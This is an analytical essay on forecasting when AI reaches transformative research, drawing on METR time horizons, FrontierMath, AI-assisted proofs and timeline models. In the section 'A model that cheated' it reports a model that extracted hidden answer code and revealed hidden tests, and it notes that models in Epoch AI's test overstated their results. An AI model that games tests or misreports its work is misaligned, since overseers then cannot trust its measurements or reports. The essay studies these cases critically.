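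For Mythos Preview, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's description of this result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A model with an even chance on each of five tasks will solve four or five of them 19% of the time and one or none another 19% of the time, so in more than a third of cases its results will make it look much more or much less capable than it is. The top of the interval is even less certain, because METR's longest task took about 30 hours and a horizon of 55 hours depends entirely on extending the curve past that point. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

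They are still good enough to place Mythos Preview on the 2023 scale. The interval of 510 to 3,300 minutes includes the 1,000 minutes of typical practical research and development but is well below the 10,000 of typical research mathematics.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the longest horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

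*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much these values depend on the human times behind them. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. That range is wide for comparing two models, but it is only about a third of an order of magnitude each way on the 2023 scale.

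Before the update, agents had already completed some programming tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. METR announced these early results, from a test called MirrorCode, in April 2026, when the longest published horizon was still about 12 hours. An agent that rebuilds an existing program can compare its work with the original and doesn't have to decide what the program should do, so weeks of such work can be easier for a machine than a day of work on an unclear request.

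### From small conjectures to the Riemann hypothesis

Models improved on FrontierMath, the collection of research-like problems with known answers, faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls predicting that models would score 32% by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. Human teams in Epoch AI's timed competition averaged 19% on a different selection of problems.

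A high score on such a test still doesn't show that a model can do research. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said the open problems that AI had helped to solve were at the level of something a strong student could do in a couple of hours. He said the biggest obstacle to high-quality mathematics was that models couldn't do long tasks: "No task that takes a human six months can the models do." Six months is 1,000 working hours, or 60,000 minutes, which lies between typical research mathematics and transformative research on the 2023 scale. Litt said that once models could do software tasks of that length, he wouldn't be surprised if they also started to do high-quality mathematical research.

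The mathematics came first. The table lists some of the results that followed, as reported by Smithsonian Magazine, the journalist Kai Williams, and Epoch AI in the log of its open-problems collection.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | How the result came about |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | A 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson | Two people prompted GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a solution |
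| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI language model resolved it |
| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture | A mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to disprove it |
| August | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 | A team worked with AI and could not separate the contributions |
| August | A Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Three people worked with Claude |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on it, with some human guidance |
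| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician guided Claude |

#### Did the shorter problems fall first?

Three of these results (the Brian–Larson conjecture, the M23 polynomial and the Hadamard matrix) solved problems in Epoch AI's collection. If the 2023 scale is right, problems for which the collection's contributors guessed shorter human times should tend to be solved first. Three cases are too few to test this. Even if the guesses had nothing to do with difficulty, three problems would be solved in order from shortest to longest one time in six. Two were also solved at almost the same time, since Epoch AI marked the M23 problem as solved on 11 August and the Hadamard problem the next day.

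The collection also changed over the year. Epoch AI added the Hadamard problem, which asks for a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, only in February. In March, it removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because it had decided that no solution to that problem would be worth publishing. That decision may well have been right, but if easy problems are removed once a machine has solved them, anyone who later studies the order of solutions will miss the earliest ones.

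The problems seem to have become more important. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* lists the Brian–Larson conjecture as "Moderately Interesting", and Brian expected that a specialist journal would publish a solution. He and Larson had failed to prove it in 2019 and in several later attempts. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Epoch AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could each solve it at least some of the time. This suggests that the first solution wasn't just luck and that a whole generation of models had become able to solve the conjecture.

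How much people helped is harder to compare. Epoch AI at first labelled the M23 result a human solution because the team would not credit the core ideas unambiguously to AI. One member wrote that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI did not solve on its own but that people probably wouldn't have solved without it, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when a yes-or-no answer is needed. By that rule, machines reached research mathematics earlier than they would if only unaided work counted.

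#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that mathematicians use to estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. In summer 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to resolve it, but the attempt produced a new result on a related question. Anthropic described that result as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

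About three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had found it with Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people had ever written before. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted the proof.

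Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since his student days, played a large part. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account: he had the search begin in an easier setting, then moved it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. Claude's failure in the summer suggests that his guidance mattered, though the model may also have improved in the meantime.

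Few people expected the proof so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include this one, by the end of the year.

Nobody knows how much human working time it takes to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the problem surely belongs at the top of the 2023 scale. Williams also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, one person could solve the problem within a career, and Masullo's working hours would be the first real measurement at the top of the scale.

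Litt had expected models to start doing six-month software tasks and high-quality mathematics at the same time. When the Riemann proof came out, the horizon for software was about a working week, or one twenty-fifth of that length. Litt had noticed a tension in his own view, because he also thought models lacked good ideas and wasn't sure more time would supply them. At least in mathematics, models came up with useful ideas before they could reliably do long tasks of other kinds.

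### Ordinary research in the same months

Results in AI research were much less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, came closer but didn't fully match it.

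Most human researchers might also have failed this test of invention, but Epoch AI's next test used work that its staff do all the time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

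METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tries to express the gap between benchmarks and real work in hours. He uses an estimate, calculated from benchmark scores, that the leading models' 80% time horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. He compares this with data on how models perform on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, which put the horizon at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. The benchmark-based estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times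 Google's.

Part of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the internal tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, it could do that only on tasks about a fifth as long, so dividing 133 by five would still leave a factor of 27. The slope may also be much flatter on real work than on METR's tasks, as it was in the MIT study of workplace tasks, and a flatter slope would exaggerate the gap in hours. The models are clearly worse at real work, but the ratio of 133 is therefore a poor measure of how much worse they are.

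### Out of order

For each of the 15 pairs formed by its six levels, the 2023 scale implies which level machines should reach first. If practical research and development still counts as unmastered, because no model met Epoch AI's standard for ordinary staff work, then 11 pairs followed the expected order, three reversed it, and one (practical and transformative research) is undecided. In those three, machines reached typical research mathematics before practical research, and the hardest mathematics before both practical and transformative research.

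The scale ordered all six pairs within mathematics correctly, and all three errors involve comparing mathematics with other research. But the score of 11 overstates the scale's accuracy, because nine of those pairs include school exercises or the olympiad, and hardly anyone in 2023 would have expected machines to master research before school exercises.

The result also depends on what counts as mastery. If a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks is enough, machines reached practical research in May 2026, before they solved the hardest mathematics and at about the same time as the first small conjectures. One clear error then remains, because the hardest mathematics came before transformative research. Christiano also made this error, which is the one that matters most to forecasters.

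#### Many attempts and one success

The comparison is slightly unfair as a test of the scale, because it sets a few famous successes in mathematics against average performance in other work. A few spectacular proofs are compatible with a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. By METR's equation, a model with that horizon has about a 0.5% chance of solving a problem that takes a person eight years, so a laboratory that tried 200 such problems could expect to solve one. Laboratories do work in such numbers; according to Williams, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026.

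For ten months of transformative research, however, the same equation gives a chance of about 4%, seven times as high. If the scale worked across fields, the laboratories' successes in transformative research should have come sooner or been more numerous. (All of this stretches the curve far beyond the tasks METR has tested, and a Weibull curve would give practically no chance in either case.)

A 4% chance of success is much less useful in research than in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out one correct proof from 200 attempts with almost no effort. To find a new training method that works among 200 proposals, someone has to run the experiments and work out which of the reports are exaggerated.

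#### Mathematics as a special case

The simplest explanation for the wrong order is that human time can't rank tasks across fields. Mathematics suits current AI systems unusually well. Companies can train models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, and an agent can work on a proof without a laboratory, permission, or guesses about what a client wants. These advantages don't make mathematics quicker for people, so the 2023 scale doesn't reflect them. METR had already found hundredfold differences between its time horizons for software and for computer use, and a shift of that size would be enough to move the hardest mathematics below transformative research.

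Williams goes further and suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics could still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's November test is consistent with this, but the weaknesses it found, such as settling for a first attempt, look more like bad working habits than a lack of intelligence, and developers might be able to train them away.

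#### The share of research that AI already does

Another explanation is that the order is only slightly wrong, because AI already does much of the research inside the laboratories. Machines could take over transformative research so gradually that nobody could date the change as they could date a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development.

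Measurements of speed point to a smaller share. If AI instantly does a share *f* of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI's share were 95%, research would go 20 times as fast. Newsroom America reports that METR's study of Anthropic found a possible twofold acceleration, which corresponds to a share of one half. The two figures are compatible, because the few decisions left to people may take a lot of time, and experiments also have to wait for computers. A count of decisions can therefore make AI's contribution look much larger than its effect on the pace of research.

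Even the factor of two is uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A smaller experiment is easier to interpret. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This is real progress on practical research, but a person was in charge throughout, as Alpöge was with the Riemann hypothesis, so the experiment doesn't show what either model could have done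 alone.

AI's growing share of research makes it plausible that machines are close to transformative research. It gives less support to the idea that machines master tasks in the order the scale ranks them. If machines were already close to level 100,000 in every field, they should have had little trouble at level 1,000, where Epoch AI's staff do much of their ordinary work. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't pick out the main findings for a routine report doesn't have a single position on the scale.

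## Estimating the distance to transformative research

A forecaster who follows a single field can use the scale without assuming that machines master every field in the same order. That field is usually software, because METR has measured it. The forecast needs a starting point, a target and a rate of progress. Several years before the 2023 scale, people were already forecasting AI from how long tasks take humans, but they used time in different ways.

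### From one second to one year

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2016) told business executives that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples were noticing suspicious behaviour on a security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The rule doesn't include a rate of progress, so it doesn't predict when machines will manage tasks that take a person a minute.

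Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used time to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model. Her effective horizon length is roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. The total number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where *F* is the number of operations per second of thinking at human speed, *H* is the horizon length in seconds, and *KP*^*α* is the number of training examples that a model with *P* parameters needs. Cotra applied this to a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. With a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per second, 3 billion parameters, *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million in 2020.

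For a transformative model, she considered three ranges of horizon length.

| Hypothesis | Median horizon length | Median training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It could be long because a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution needed whole generations to select for that ability. But skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the computer game Dota won 20-minute games with a training horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

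Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, used time to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-hour AGI would do well at exams and legal opinions, a one-month AGI would make scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Ngo rated the systems of 2023 as one-second AGIs that were close to being one-minute AGIs.

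In the comments, Ngo guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, so that in six or seven years systems would work coherently over several days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected growth to start slower and then accelerate. He thought systems good at all half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to do much longer ones, and would also speed up AI research. He estimated that a transformative model would take about 10²⁹ operations to train, and thought Cotra, Christiano and others had something like 10³⁶ in mind. He attributed the difference to disagreement over whether models need to train on long tasks to become good at them.

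### Christiano's estimate in computing power

In the 2023 thread about the olympiad bet, Christiano wrote that he would be surprised if three to four orders of magnitude more computing power weren't enough to get from IMO gold to transformative research. Better algorithms could replace some of that computing power, but developers would also have to create data and feedback for particular research tasks, as they had for the olympiad. If an AI had won gold in 2023, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030.

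This estimate assumes a rate for converting computing power into task length. Christiano estimated that the hardest mathematics takes two to three orders of magnitude more human time than olympiad problems, and that transformative research takes less than the hardest mathematics. If three to four orders of magnitude more computing power cover at most three orders of magnitude in task length, a task ten times as long requires at least ten times as much computing power. Cotra's formula includes a similar conversion, since multiplying *H* by ten multiplies *C* by ten. But *H* is the delay before useful feedback in training, and the tasks a model can do may take humans much longer than that.

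For several years, time horizons seemed to grow in proportion to computing power. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the growth of METR's estimates, both had grown three- to fourfold a year. From 2024, horizons grew about tenfold a year, while spending on computing power grew no faster than before. If computing power grew 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold longer horizon came with only about half an order of magnitude more computing power. At that rate, lengthening tasks by three orders of magnitude would take 1.6 orders of magnitude more computing power.

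The post attributed the change to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a sizeable share of available computing power. No slowdown was visible by November 2026, when the longest horizon was reportedly still doubling every 3.6 months. Both conversion rates are uncertain because algorithms and training data improved over the same years, and growth rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

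Christiano's estimate also depends on how one counts progress. If one counts only computing power and it grows 3.5-fold a year, three to four orders of magnitude take 5.5 to 7.4 years. According to the same post, effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same increase takes three to four years. Counting from the gold medals of July 2025, transformative research would then arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

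A takeoff model from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives a similar estimate for a different gap. The best guess in the model is that AI that can do all tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI that can do 20% of them. In the median simulation, this increase takes three years because investment rises and AI speeds up its own development.

### Counting the doublings

METR's measurements let forecasters leave out computing power and extend the growth in task length directly. If the horizon is now *h*, the target is *T* and the horizon doubles every *D* years, the wait is

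$$D \log_2\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. The 2023 scale puts transformative research at 100,000 minutes, which is about 104 times as long as 16 hours, or 6.7 doublings. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 130 days for models since 2023 and every seven months over the whole period from 2019. From May 2026, 6.7 doublings would take 2.4 years at the faster rate, ending in autumn 2028, and 3.9 years at the slower rate, ending in spring 2030.

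The next table shows how the wait changes with the target and the required success rate. The estimates for 80% success start from the 3.1 hours that Metavert gives for the same model.

| Target | 50% success, 130 days | 50% success, 7 months | 80% success, 130 days | 80% success, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 minutes (10 months) | 2.4 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
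| 10 years of work | 3.7 years | 6.0 years | 4.5 years | 7.4 years |

Raising the target from one month of work to ten years, a factor of 120, adds only 2.5 years at the faster rate. If growth stays exponential, even a large error in *T* shifts the estimated date by only a few years. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets because it affects every doubling.

5.4 doublings remain from the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. They would take until October 2028 at 130 days each, almost the same date as before, or until the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months each.

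The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress seems. In Metavert's figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months apart, the 50% horizon rose from 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The jump in the 50% horizon led some people to revise their timelines, but a forecaster who cared about reliable work would have seen little change.

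### What a ten-month horizon would allow

If the trend continued that far, a model would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person ten months by these dates. Treating them as dates for transformative research assumes that a model with that horizon could do the research.

Ngo thinks people can almost always split projects that take many years into parts that don't require knowing everything about the whole. If so, a system that could do any year of expert work could do longer projects piece by piece, and the target may not be much longer than a year.

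A commenter under Ngo's post doubted that length is the right measure. He had spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. By the end, he could immediately list the consequences of any change to the design, using concepts he had built for that one device. He thought language models couldn't do such work without new breakthroughs in algorithms, however long they ran, but he expected them to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, though this would also take a person about a month. Ngo agreed that models wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be shorter than people who ignored task length would predict.

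Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the gap can be very wide. It forecast that, at the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. If that forecast is right, models have already passed 100,000 minutes on one class of software tasks without transforming research. The target therefore has to specify what kind of ten-month task the model can do.

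### What timeline models assume

The best-known attempt to predict dates from time horizons uses a narrower milestone than transformative research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, which it defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Forecasters disagree about the horizon this would require. Kokotajlo's median estimate was an 80% horizon of three years, which he lowered to one year in early 2026 because of Claude Opus 4.6. Other forecasts have used a threshold of 125 years. An 80% horizon that starts at 3.1 hours and doubles every 130 days would reach one working year in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was earlier, in mid-2028, because the group's model allows later doublings to come faster than earlier ones.

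The size of the acceleration is largely a guess. One reviewer of the model pointed out that changing this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. By mid-2026, the group itself listed two serious weaknesses of the method: nobody knew which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about the acceleration.

The group now gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when coding is fully automated. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. His forecasts from horizons and from company revenue gave about the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks,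 because he guessed the parameters for all three forecasts and the group admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Uplift has a clearer endpoint than task length, but it is harder to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that its trials of programmers had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to help with a lot.

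### Four curves through the same points

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss questioned whether the data show exponential growth at all. Moss reanalysed METR's results with item-response theory and fitted four curves for the growth of ability. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Two allowed growth to accelerate, and the fourth levelled off. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ.

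| Growth of ability | 1 month at 50% success | 125 years at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss's dates for one month of work are later than the table of doublings implies, probably in part because the data ended before Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The dates from the three rising curves differ by ten months for one month of work, and by two and a half years for 125 years of work. Transformative research, at ten months of work, is much nearer the one-month target, so the choice among these three curves matters less for it than for the 125-year threshold. The levelling curve is the serious problem, because the data don't rule it out. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a certain date, but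 the data barely constrained that date.

METR researchers replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that they expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full period best. Moss then added the older models and found much the same ambiguity.

The analyses also disagreed about reliability. Moss distinguished between a model's horizon on tasks of average difficulty for their length and its horizon on tasks picked at random. At 80% success, the second is about ten times shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 by the second, while METR reported 42. A statistician working with METR also used the second definition, but got horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's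 were so short because they included tasks whose human times METR had only estimated, and errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. On Moss's figures, switching to the second definition delays the projected date for a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months.

Longer tasks could show which curve is right. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and adds that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. At that rate, one attempt at a 100,000-minute task would cost at least $83,000 and take ten months. In that time, the leading horizon would grow about fivefold if it kept growing as fast as it has recently.

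### Flaws in the tasks and human times

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody should extrapolate the trend, because METR's tasks are contrived and its measurements of human time are unsound. From the published descriptions of 35 task families, he found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks, so models might have seen the answers in training. METR timed only a few people on each task, mostly from its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest.

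Defenders often reply that such errors hardly affect the trend. If every human time were ten times too long, the current horizon would be as well, and reaching 100,000 minutes would take 3.3 more doublings, or 1.2 more years at the faster rate.

Witkin answers that the errors may grow with task length. Specialists might be barely faster than METR's contractors on short tasks but much faster on long ones, in which case horizons would be growing more slowly than METR reports. Suppose, for example, that the true time in minutes is the measured time raised to the power 0.8. A measured horizon of 960 minutes would then be a true horizon of 243 minutes, and the doubling time would be 162 days instead of 130. Reaching 100,000 true minutes would take 3.9 years instead of 2.4. This delay is longer than most errors in the human times would cause, but the horizon would still grow exponentially.

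The limited evidence on specialists suggests the opposite. METR's contractors needed a roughly fixed amount of extra time on unfamiliar code, which inflates the measured length of short tasks by a larger proportion than that of long ones, so measured horizons would grow more slowly than true ones. Witkin's concern about memorised answers is harder to dismiss, because memorisation could affect long and short tasks differently, and nobody outside the AI companies can check what the models saw in training.

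Other defenders point to METR's comparison of different fields, in which METR found none where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Witkin replied in Transformer, the site that published the critique, that many of the human times in this comparison are annotators' guesses and that the tasks are no more realistic. The comparison also doesn't support a single rate for all fields. Horizons for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year, and at that pace 6.7 doublings would take 11 years.

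### No natural unit of capability

Another criticism applies even if every human time is exact. An increase of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has a unit of AI capability with this property, and measuring METR's horizon in hours does not provide one. The logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks it completes, with each extra 6% or so corresponding to a doubling of the horizon. The same results can therefore appear as steady improvement or as exponential growth, depending on whether the vertical axis shows the share of tasks completed or the horizon.

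Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, so this one upgrade would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The exponential growth in horizons may come from people rather than machines, since the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

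This objection does not rule out forecasting dates. A forecast requires a threshold that models must cross and a measure that moves predictably towards it, and neither has to be in equal units of capability. But without such a unit, forecasters have no theoretical reason to expect the logarithm of the horizon to keep rising in a straight line. They are relying on the past pattern, which METR's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes complicates.

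The faster growth since 2024 could be partly an effect of measurement. METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up when models reached them. This wouldn't be a reason to expect a return to the seven-month doubling time, because models have now progressed beyond the short tasks.

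### A model that cheated

Starting points became much less certain in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

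The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 100,000 minutes if the horizon doubled every 130 days.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.6 years |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.6 years |
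| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Less than a year |

The interval in the second row extends to nearly six working years. Taken literally, this means the model may already have passed the target. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research.

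That conclusion is reasonable, but it uses the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend. The problem also affects other models. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 which found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

### Experiments and judgement

Even an honest model with a ten-month horizon might not speed up research very much, because human working time doesn't include time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project requires ten months of work and 15 months in which the researchers can only wait. If an AI system does the work in a week, the project takes just over 15 months instead of 25, so it finishes about 1.6 times as fast. The system could shorten the wait by running experiments in parallel, if the laboratory has the equipment, or by choosing fewer and better experiments.

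Choosing research ideas well requires judgement, which METR's tasks hardly test. As Lee points out, goals often change during real projects, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Early results suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, but only where the outcome can be verified.

Developers could train a model's judgement on short projects and hope it carries over to long ones, as Cotra suggested in 2020 for other skills. If it doesn't, they may have to wait months or years for each result showing whether a choice was good. Running more copies of the model would give them more results at once, but wouldn't make the first one arrive sooner.
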